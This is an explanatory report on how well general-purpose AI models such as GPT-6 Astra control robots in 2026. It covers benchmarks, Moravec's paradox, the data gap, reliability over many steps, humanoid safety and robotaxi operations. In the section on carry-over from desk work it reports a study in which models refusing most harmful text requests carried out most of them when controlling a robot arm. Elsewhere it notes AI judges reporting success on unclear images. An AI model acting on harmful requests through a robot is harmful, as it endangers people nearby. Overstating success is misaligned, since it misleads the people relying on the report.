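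Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score but was the slowest. It sometimes held an arm out for so long while thinking that the arm overheated and the attempt ended.

### Whether the score can keep doubling

Leet and colleagues also plotted the record score against model release dates and found that the record doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. That looks about twice as fast as METR's newest trend for software tasks, in which the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

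The two trends aren't comparable, because scores are capped at 100% while task length has no limit. A score of 48.4% can double only log₂(100/48.4), or 1.05, more times, which would take 56 days at 53.9 days per doubling. Since the record dates from October, the trend implies perfect scores on all six tasks by the end of December, which is implausible given the results with the bottles. The data also cover only four months, enough time for about two doublings. When Leet and colleagues resampled their results to test the estimate, Argon failed to set a record in 55% of the samples, and in those cases the doubling time was closer to 42 days.

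Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, are a more sensible measure. If we treat the score as a rough success rate, 48.4% means slightly less than one success per failure, 90% means nine successes per failure, and 99% means 99. Going from 48.4% to 90% nearly doubles the score and multiplies the odds by almost ten, while going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but multiplies the odds by eleven. Most of the improvement that a dependable robot needs would therefore hardly show on Leet and colleagues' chart, even if it took years.

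A November result also gives some reason for caution about the short-term trend. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots follow instructions, includes results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On twelve of its scenes, with five attempts at each, the older model succeeded 51 times out of 60 and the newer one 49 times. The samples are too small to show that the newer model is worse, but they give no sign that it fails less often.

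General-purpose models almost certainly became much better at controlling robots in 2026. In July tests by Berman and colleagues, the best model completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when controlling the robot directly, and several models completed none. We have no rate of improvement that forecasters should extend into 2027.

### What extra time buys

One team got far better results with the same make of arm. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on five kinds of task, including assembling parts, throwing at a target and folding a towel. According to Leet and colleagues, Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight setups.

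The main difference was probably how long the models could work. Jia and colleagues' runs took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars, and a limit of 40 actions would presumably have cut many of them short. Jia and colleagues also let Astra write and run its own programs for moving the arm, and gave it a wrist camera that measures depth. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the extra time. But on one assembly task in Jia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the weaker models in Leet and colleagues' test, succeeded every time, as Astra did. Leet and colleagues observed that models rarely get stuck and usually make steady progress until they finish, run out of actions or do something they can't undo.

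*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a joint team linked to SenseNova, the Chinese company SenseTime's family of AI models, tested Astra in simulation with up to ten times the usual number of steps, after it had studied the demonstrations that developers use to train ordinary policies. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, to 81.9%. An average attempt then took more than three hours, although the benchmark's normal limits allow only 8 to 76 seconds of motion. This was possible because the simulator stops while the model thinks.

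When the SenseNova group moved to eight real robots, usually with an hour per attempt, Astra did well only on the easiest kind of task. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts. More time couldn't make up for a dropped object, and it gave the motors longer to overheat. Two of the three plug attempts on one arm ended when a collision triggered a fault that Astra couldn't clear. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) found similar differences between tasks. On a real arm, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra Pro folded a towel in nine of ten trials, put a ball in a drawer in four, and moved a bowl in one. The paper's own system, which improves through practice, did better on all three tasks, especially the drawer and the bowl.

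The SenseNova group also built a simulated apartment in which time kept running. There, Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. By the time it did so, about 90 seconds later, the egg was charred. Grid Robotics describes a larger test of the same problem, in which eight models steered through a simulated city. They completed 19.8% of the hardest routes safely when the simulation paused for them and 0.7% when it didn't.

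Jia and colleagues' 80% and Leet and colleagues' 48% measure different things. The first is good evidence that general-purpose models can demonstrate a range of physical skills. The second is closer to what matters to an employer who wants work done quickly, although even 40 actions is a generous allowance by that standard. In another test that Grid Robotics cites, coding agents controlling a real arm took about half an hour on tasks that take a person 20 seconds.

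### Pairing a general model with a trained policy

One remedy, having a general-purpose model supervise a fast trained policy that makes the movements, worked poorly in July. Berman and colleagues paired several general-purpose models with a VLA called MolmoAct on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general-purpose model could accept, change or replace it. The pairs did far better than the general-purpose models alone, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest general-purpose model overall, interfered too often with movements that would have worked.

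Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, where Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Berman and colleagues also found that a simple aid could matter as much as a better model. When they gave Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the distance to any point in the gripper camera's view, its success rate when controlling the robot directly rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. Apparently, it had often chosen the right action but failed to locate objects precisely.

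Two months later, the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that supervision helped on familiar tasks too. It paired Astra with π0.5, a VLA from the American startup Physical Intelligence. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 26% for Astra alone and about 16% for π0.5 in published results. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movements, and Astra's corrections could be small. In a separate disk-stacking task, for example, π0.5 was about to release a disk that was still above the pile. Astra lowered the disk until it touched the pile, then handed control back.

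On another benchmark, RoboLab, Astra instead did better alone. It succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 92% when combined with π0.5, which managed only 36% by itself. The Galbot Team suggests two reasons. RoboLab consists mostly of picking things up and putting them down with one arm, which Astra already does well. And π0.5 had been trained on RoboDojo's tasks but not RoboLab's, so many of its proposals were bad and Astra had to correct them.

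Grid Robotics reports a similar result from a different benchmark. When researchers allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to act only through ready-made skills, its success rate rose from 11% to 63%, but the same restriction reduced Astra's from 92% to 61%. As general-purpose models improve, combining them with specialists will be worthwhile only if the specialists are better too.

How Astra and π0.5 divide the work also matters. In the SenseNova group's experiments, when Astra only set goals and π0.5 carried them out, the pair succeeded in 5.8% of attempts, slightly less than π0.5 alone. When Astra checked each proposal before the robot moved, success rose to as much as 25.8%.

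### The specialist systems that Astra didn't face

Astra's first place on RoboDojo doesn't show that it beats the best specialist robots. The 40 policies were those on the public leaderboard on September 10, 2026. They included π0.5 and an older model from Physical Intelligence, but nothing from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics project or from the American robotics companies Generalist and Figure.

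These developers already combine general and specialized models, but they do it differently. Gemini Robotics uses layered control, in which one model interprets the request and another moves the robot. Figure's Helix, announced in February 2025, links its two models more closely. A slow vision-language model sends a stream of numbers, instead of written commands, to a fast policy that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

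Physical Intelligence has focused on models that learn from practice. In November 2025, it reported that a successor to π0.5 could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. Training the model on its own attempts had roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

Generalist said in August 2026 that its GEN-1.5 model could learn a task from one demonstration. Astra seems to lack this ability, at least in the form Zhang and colleagues tested. On 34 RoboDojo tasks, it succeeded in 22.9% of attempts without a demonstration. After seeing images and gripper positions from one successful run in a different layout, it succeeded in 17.9%, and a written description of the run reduced that to 12.9%. Astra may have copied positions that didn't fit the new layout.

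Company demonstrations are hard to compare with these results because each company picks its own tasks and conditions. Policies trained for robots also look less capable in independent tests on real hardware, and they are still far from dependable when someone else chooses the tasks. In RoboDojo's official trials of 18 tasks on real robot arms, π0.5 completed 12.8% of attempts and a newer policy, OpenWAM-α, completed 24.4%.

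### How much ability carries over from desk work

General-purpose models do best on physical tasks where the hard part is knowing what to do. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested Astra on 16 simulated tasks that require the robot to remember something, such as how often an event has happened or where a hidden object is. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, compared with 60.8% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard and 90.5% for people, though people used a different interface. In the Galbot Team's tests, Astra also followed written directions through simulated buildings in 46 of 50 attempts, compared with 36 for the best specialized navigation system.

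Astra's advantage disappears when the movement itself is difficult. The Galbot Team had Astra turn a cylinder in the fingers of a simulated hand. It kept the cylinder at the right angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a small policy trained only for this task. Astra could often hold an object securely, but turning one requires some fingers to let go and find a new place while the others keep their grip. Zhou and colleagues designed a set of tasks with simple instructions but awkward movements, such as turning an object while moving it along an exact path. Astra completed 11.1% of them.

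Walking was harder still. Each half-second of movement required 1,625 numbers that had to be consistent with one another. Astra tried one obstacle course five times and never reached the end. Its last attempt lasted 30 seconds in the simulation but took almost three hours to run, with 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each.

Even so, some of what Astra does well looks like reasoning applied to a physical problem. In one of the SenseNova group's experiments, a real robot had to put a flower in a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, so its camera couldn't see the opening of the vase. Astra moved the robot's other arm until its camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. Policies trained on teleoperation rarely learn to do this, because the people steering the robot usually watch with their own eyes and have no reason to move a camera.

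The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same controls and instructions, so the difference must come from the models. Astra may do better because its vision and spatial reasoning improved, or because OpenAI trained it on more robot data. Only the first explanation would mean that progress in cognitive work also leads to progress in robots.

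AI models' caution in text carries over poorly to controlling robots. Grid Robotics cites a study in which six frontier models refused 72% of harmful requests made in text, but only 18% when they were controlling a real robot arm.

A model can also use its desk-work skills to control a robot indirectly, by building a specialized controller instead of moving the robot itself. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands, a task that needs new commands 20 times a second. After 33 tries, its program scored 0.90 out of 1 on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", slightly better than a policy trained for the piece. Its program for a Chopin nocturne scored only 0.60 after 150 tries.

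*Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes a more ambitious version called ENPIRE, in which coding agents train policies on real robots. The agents repeatedly reset the scene, run the policy, check the result and improve the training. Their policies reached a 99% success rate on dexterous tasks such as organizing a box of pins. Each policy covers a narrow job, and somebody still has to supply the robot and a reliable way to check the outcome. But this approach uses what models are already good at and doesn't require a slow model to control every movement. If automated research speeds up robotics, as Kokotajlo expects, it will probably look more like ENPIRE than like Astra steering a gripper.

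## What physical work demands that text and code do not

GPT-6 Astra is much better at working out what a robot should do than at making the robot do it. Roboticists noticed a similar mismatch in far weaker machines decades ago and called it Moravec's paradox. Physical work is hard for several separate reasons, and some of them could disappear much sooner than others, so the paradox may not reliably explain why Altman put robots last or predict which jobs AI will learn next.

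### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, and on his account it feels difficult because people are still bad at it.

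*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) roughly estimates how the brain compares with computers at arithmetic and sight. A person doing long division uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If the same brain were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion a second, about a million times as many as an early computer. People have the advantage in sight. The retina checks a million patches of an image for edges and motion about ten times a second, and a computer needs a few hundred instructions for each check. A computer would therefore need more than a billion instructions a second to match a piece of tissue a tenth of a millimeter thick.

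Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap, and estimated that matching a human brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) writes that a single Nvidia H100 AI chip already has about as much raw processing power as a brain. Yet no robot has hands as capable as a child's, so computing power can't have been the only thing missing.

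Erdil, who now expects laundry-folding robots by 2027, gives a more careful version of the evolutionary account. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain hold about 100 million megabytes. Genes therefore can't store a person's skills, only a design for a brain that learns them. Evolution would have improved this design most for skills that are very old and very valuable for survival. People end up almost equally good at these skills, which makes the skills look easy. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but hardly anyone is ten times as good as someone else at picking up a cup. Erdil suggests that AI will tend to automate a skill earlier if the best people are far ahead of the average person with the same training. He therefore predicted that AI would automate software and the abstract parts of mathematics and science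 early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

He published this prediction in December 2024, and so far events have followed it. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, calls the paradox "neither true nor useful" in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that it seems true only because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind. They mostly discuss tasks on which people and computers differ, which makes human and computer abilities look like opposites.

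Narayanan's objection is a good one against a general law, but it doesn't refute Erdil's list, which compares particular jobs. However, another explanation predicts the list equally well, because mathematics and programming also have automatic checks and huge numbers of written examples. Comparing physical skills with one another helps separate the two explanations. On the evolutionary account, walking should be harder to reproduce than skilled use of the hands because it is far older, but robots learned to walk first. Speakers at Fortune's December conference warned that many robots still struggled to grab a glass of water, despite their impressive backflips (Fortune, 2025).

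The likely reason is that robots can practice walking quickly in simulation. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which a four-legged robot learned to cross uneven ground in about twenty minutes by training as thousands of simulated copies at once. Simulators reproduce the motion of stiff legs well, but they are much worse at reproducing fingers closing on a wet glass.

The survey lists four conditions that have helped software agents. The agents can read and write their working material directly, check results automatically, learn from decades of public examples, and practice in environments that developers can copy and reset. All four conditions are weaker in physical work, and weakening even one can make agents much less capable. When agents have to use ordinary programs through pixels and mouse clicks, their time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning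 tasks, though these horizons are growing at a similar rate.

Moravec's paradox describes the order of Altman's steps better than it explains it, and is poor evidence that robots must arrive late. Narayanan points out that people once used the paradox to explain why computers couldn't recognize objects. Around 2012, computers suddenly could, using methods whose main ideas mostly predated Moravec's book.

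### Hands that can't feel

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. Brooks's own companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. He was responding to Figure and Tesla, which planned to train their robots on video of people doing ordinary tasks. Video can show where fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip.

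Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with numbed fingertips. She can still see the match and feel with the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip within tens of milliseconds.

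He also has a historical argument. AI learned to recognize speech and images from recordings, and engineers had spent generations working out how to record sound and pictures so that people elsewhere could understand them. There is no established way to record what a hand feels and play it back, so there is no large collection of touch data for a model to learn from.

One reader of the essay suggested that enough video might make up for missing touch, just as language models mastered language without experiencing the things that words refer to, which many experts had thought impossible. This is a serious possibility, but as the reader conceded, language models had the whole internet to learn from, and there is nothing comparable for dexterity. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity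 is very different from other people's. Without touch, for instance, nobody can find the right object in a bag by feel.

Three months after Brooks's essay, robots without a sense of touch surprised his colleague Benjie Holson. Brooks had quoted Holson on what robots trained by teleoperation lacked, including force feedback, fine finger control and precision better than one to three centimeters. Holson had also proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of fifteen household challenges designed to be beyond the abilities of such robots. One was to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out.

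Physical Intelligence took up the challenge in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) describes how the company's π0.6 robot attempted tasks involving doors, keys and a greasy pan. Holson told Scientific American that it was "wild" to see robots do almost all the challenges within three months, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensing.

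These were demonstrations, and some were easier than the original challenge. Koetsier notes in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports* that a wooden block stood in for dog poop. Holson has since set harder tasks that involve the whole body in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, such as helping a person carry a coffee table through a door, taking out the trash, and getting into a car and buckling up.

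Cameras can partly replace touch. The stronger models in Leet and colleagues' tests lifted a bowl slightly to see whether they had grasped it. But that takes time, and it doesn't work when the hand hides the object. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that robots struggle to insert objects reliably by sight alone, which fits Astra's eleven failures with a plug. In one study of four simulated tasks, adding touch readings to the examples given to a system raised its average success rate from 15.75% to 24%.

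Brooks has a commercial interest, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids. His main claim is that robots won't match human hands by watching video, and none of these results refutes it. But a robot can be useful without matching human hands. Holson's surprise suggests that robots can do much housework without a sense of touch, though probably not all of it.

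### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need a different kind of data, video matched with their own movements. The largest such collection he knew of contained about one year's worth. If companies kept adding one year of data per year, the robot data would catch up in about 100,000 years.

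A rough calculation supports the first of these figures. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 131 million words a year (250 × 60 × 24 × 365). In 100,000 years, they would read about 13 trillion words, roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model.

The date is much less reliable, because it holds only if data collection never speeds up. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording nonstop would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. If the world's total started at one year of data and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Goldberg uses the absurd date to argue that companies need a faster way to collect data, and he reviews the options.

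Teleoperation gives the most accurate data, but it is slow. Fifty people on three continents spent a year collecting DROID, a well-known dataset that contains about 350 hours of robot activity. Simulation is fast and works well for robots that walk or fly, but in manipulation an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. *Which AI for robotics?* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a roadmap that Goldberg also worked on, likewise says that simulators have particular trouble with contact forces and soft surfaces.

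YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Even if every minute showed hands at work, that would fill only about a third of the gap. Exact three-dimensional finger movements are also very hard to recover from flat video, and, as Brooks complains, video doesn't record forces.

Goldberg prefers to let working robots collect the data. Ambi Robotics, which he cofounded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Ambi combines learning with conventional engineering, such as inverse kinematics, to make the machines good enough to sell. Goldberg hopes robots like these can expand into related tasks, as Ambi's did from sorting packages to stacking them.

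With this method, a general-purpose robot needs varied experience before anyone will put it to work, but it can't get that experience until someone does. Narrow jobs don't provide it, since sorting packages teaches a robot little about cooking. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a related limit: developers have to wait for failures to happen in the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects. Billard and colleagues think that for some tasks, trial and error on real hardware would destroy too many robots.

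All four approaches aim to produce more robot data. Another approach is to use general-purpose models to reduce the need for it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that a model like Astra can adapt to new situations using what it learned from text and images. Developers had hoped to achieve this adaptability by collecting more varied robot data. Astra's results with unfamiliar instructions support the argument, although OpenAI may have trained it on some robot data. Its failures at precise movements suggest that models still have to learn about physical contact from something other than text and images.

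Goldberg's ratio probably overstates how much robot data is needed. A robot doesn't have to learn what a dishwasher is by loading one if it already knows from text. People also learn to use their hands with far less experience, since a twenty-year-old has been awake for only about 13 years. But nobody has a good estimate of how much robot data is enough, so we can't use the gap to forecast a date.

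### A world that doesn't wait

Even with perfect data, the scene around a robot can change before the frontier model controlling it decides what to do, as happened with Astra's charred egg. A coding agent can usually think for a minute while its files stay the same.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a robot that is grasping a red cup when its owner asks for the blue one instead. Before it reaches for the blue cup, the robot has to confirm that its arm has stopped and its body is in a safe position, not just cancel the first command and issue a second. The survey proposes a fast monitor that watches for such events and can stop the arm without waiting for the slow model.

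A robot also has less information about what it is working with. A coding agent can open a file and read exactly what it contains, but a robot can't see how heavy a box is or how slippery its sides are. The robot's own body changes too. Motors heat up and batteries weaken over a day's work, so the same command can produce a weaker movement. One study in simulation changed only the robot's hardware and setup, including how its cameras were mounted and how its gripper pads behaved. With the largest changes, the combined success rate of eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

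Many physical actions are irreversible. A coding agent that breaks a program can go back to the saved version and try again. It usually loses a few seconds to a failed test and learns what to fix. A robot that drops a glass can't undo the drop, and it now has to clean up the pieces, which is more dangerous than the task it failed at and may be harder.

### Twenty steps in a row

Most chores take many steps, so small error rates add up. A robot that completes each step with probability p will complete n steps with probability p^n, assuming errors are independent and can't be repaired. It would then finish a 20-step chore 82% of the time at 99% reliability per step, and 98% of the time at 99.9%.

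| Success per step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

A robot that does a daily chore with a 98% success rate fails about seven times a year. Moravec's experience with industrial robots suggests that this isn't good enough. Customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but they forgave one misstep in six months. If the chore has 20 steps, failing only once in six months requires a success rate of about 99.97% per step.

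Real robots can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which makes them much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of steps, notices nine out of ten failures, and can retry each of those steps once with the same chance of success. Its effective success rate per step is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9%. The robot is no more skillful at each attempt, but it now finishes the 20-step chore 98% of the time instead of 82%.

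But that holds only if every failure is repairable. If half of them are like the dropped glass, the robot can retry only 45% of its failures, and it finishes the chore 89% of the time. Careful design can help. For example, the robot can check its grip over the counter before it carries the glass across the room.

The other assumption is that the robot can detect its own failures. A coding agent gets an error message, but a robot usually has to judge from a camera image whether, for example, a plug is fully in its socket. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that AI models judging such images tend to report success when the image is unclear. Stricter checking can waste time through false alarms. One analysis found that if a robot stops and starts over at every alarm, even an otherwise ideal failure detector wastes more than it saves once its false alarm rate exceeds 2% to 3.3%.

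The formula isn't exact for real robots, because their mistakes cluster, as language models' mistakes do. For example, a robot might clear one kitchen perfectly every day and fail every day in the kitchen next door.

### Four levels of delegated work

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes measuring progress by how much responsibility a robot can reliably carry alone. It describes four levels and illustrates them all with an example about breakfast.

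| Level | Example | Where robots stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primitive | Pick up a cup | Robots do this in ordinary, unstructured places |
| 2. Task | Make and serve coffee | Robots complete some tasks, with high reliability on a few narrow ones |
| 3. Workflow | Prepare breakfast for four | A few demonstrations by single companies |
| 4. Role | Manage breakfast every day, around the household's plans | None reported in unstructured places without human repair |

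The best second-level result in the survey comes from the robotics company Sunday, which reports that its robot folded laundry successfully 99.1% of the time in homes it hadn't seen. If a job like that took 20 steps, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time, counting steps it got right after fixing a mistake.

A workflow is harder than a series of tasks. Someone cooking breakfast for four has to start the coffee before the eggs, share one stove between two pans and change the plan when the milk runs out. A workflow also has many more steps, and a robot with a 99.9% chance of success at each step has only an 82% chance of completing 200 steps without a failure. The main evidence that robots have begun to reach this level is an hour-long laundry-room demonstration by Dyna Robotics. In simulation, a robot with a lasting memory has worked through a series of tasks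 for more than three hours.

A role continues after each job is finished, so the robot has to remember that a cupboard is locked and that one child doesn't eat eggs, and keep working as its parts wear. Researchers have developed some of these abilities separately. Some robots, for example, keep notes about a house between visits. But none of the benchmarks in the survey tests a role that lasts for days, or even a workflow whose tasks share resources and deadlines, so the usual scores wouldn't show it if robots reached these levels soon.

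Altman's forecast of "robots that can do tasks in the real world" corresponds to the second level, which robots have already reached for some tasks. The same essay also describes robots that run mines and factories, which would need the fourth level.

### Walking robots and the people near them

A robot that does its job perfectly can still be dangerous if it falls on someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking humanoid, and notes that people rarely stand close to a walking one in the companies' own videos.

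He attributes the danger to how these robots balance. Human legs are springy, and their tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next. Most humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors, which correct a stumble by quickly putting a lot of energy into the legs. If the correction works, the energy drains away as the legs push against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs can swing freely with that energy and hit someone nearby.

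Large humanoid robots can be dangerous even when small ones seem harmless. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, so its limbs carry eight times as much energy at the same speed. It also falls from twice the height, so the fall releases sixteen times as much energy. Cutting the power is a common way to make a machine safe, but a robot that needs power to stay upright will fall.

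A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that work was under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids. Until then, factories can keep the robots in an area without people, as they already do with many industrial arms. The commenter gave 24 months as a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave that area in an industrial setting. Brooks answered, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicts that walking humanoids will still be too unsafe to be close to people after 2036 unless someone invents new mechanical systems for them.

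Separating robots from people works in a factory but not in a home. It also weakens the case for a human shape, which is supposed to let robots use spaces built for people. A general-purpose robot could avoid much of the danger by having wheels and a heavy base, which would keep it upright when the power fails, though its arms could still hurt someone and it couldn't climb stairs. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to roll. OpenAI hasn't said whether its own robots will walk.

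## Robots in use, and how fast their number can grow

In September 2026, driverless cars gave more than 1.5 million rides in California. They are the best evidence that robots can work among the public with very little help, though they only drive. Humanoid robots are much rarer, and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or marketing. Even if a skilled general-purpose robot appeared tomorrow, manufacturers would need years to build enough of them to affect the economy. The number of years would depend on the supply of gears and factories, and on how much of the building robots could do.

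### Driverless taxis and their remote helpers

The California cars belong to Waymo, a sister company of Google. The figure of 1,528,823 rides, up 50% from a year earlier, comes from data that Waymo files with the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo served 14 cities by then, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

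When a Waymo car can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker. The worker gives advice but doesn't steer, and the car can reject the advice. Early in 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that all seven refused to say.

In California, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times from July to September, or about once every 206 miles. That is four stops per 100 rides, but the cars drove almost half of those miles without a passenger. If stops were as frequent per mile with a passenger as without, an average ride of 4.25 miles would have about a 2% chance of including one.

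Waymo's cars drive themselves rather than being driven remotely. In February, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If the California rate of stops had applied to the whole fleet then, each worker would have handled one stop about every 36 minutes. This estimate combines figures from different months and leaves out any help given to moving cars, as well as the people who clean, charge and retrieve them.

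In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for driverless cars, because it determines whether they make money. Waymo's rate per mile was the same in the third quarter as in the second. Unless that rate falls, a fleet five times as large will need about five times as many human helpers.

Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however slight. The cars still make serious mistakes, and their remote helpers can cause them. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote helper gave it incorrect information. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

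Tesla's service is much smaller and harder to judge. In July, the company said its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor aboard and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By September 3, it claimed a million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), a distance Waymo's cars drive in about two days.

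"Notable" is Tesla's own word. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had filed 36 incident reports with the federal regulator by September. Some of the cars had a safety monitor aboard, so we can't divide 36 by the million unsupervised miles to get a crash rate. A remote worker was driving in five of the incidents. One of those five cars hit a parked car at 0.4 miles per hour, and another drove over a curb and into a fence at 8 miles per hour.

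Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is to be expected because crash reports leave out takeovers that went well. The reports do confirm that Tesla, unlike Waymo, sometimes has people drive its cars remotely, which it allows at up to 10 miles per hour.

Tesla's newer Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Only four happened in driverless service, at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's Turkish account, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver.

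Amazon's Zoox has barely started charging for rides. Its shuttles have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so the company needed an exemption from federal safety rules. It received one on July 30, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, and planned to start paid service in Las Vegas in August, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

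### Robots in warehouses, factories and homes

Robots used commercially to handle objects are mostly single-purpose machines. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, mainly for electronics and car factories, and about 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million warehouse robots, many of which carry shelves or packages across the floor. Robots that pick up varied objects, like Ambi's package sorters, are a newer and smaller business.

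Humanoid robots have done some paid factory work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. This is one of the more detailed public accounts of a humanoid at work, but it comes from Figure itself and covers one repetitive task. Agility, whose Digit robots carry bins in warehouses, has a factory designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière put its actual output at 150 to 500.

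Home robots depend more openly on people. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. The company planned to have its employees steer the robot, with the owner's permission, through chores it hadn't yet learned. Such a robot could be useful from the first day, but you couldn't tell from a clean kitchen alone whether the robot had worked on its own or a person had steered it.

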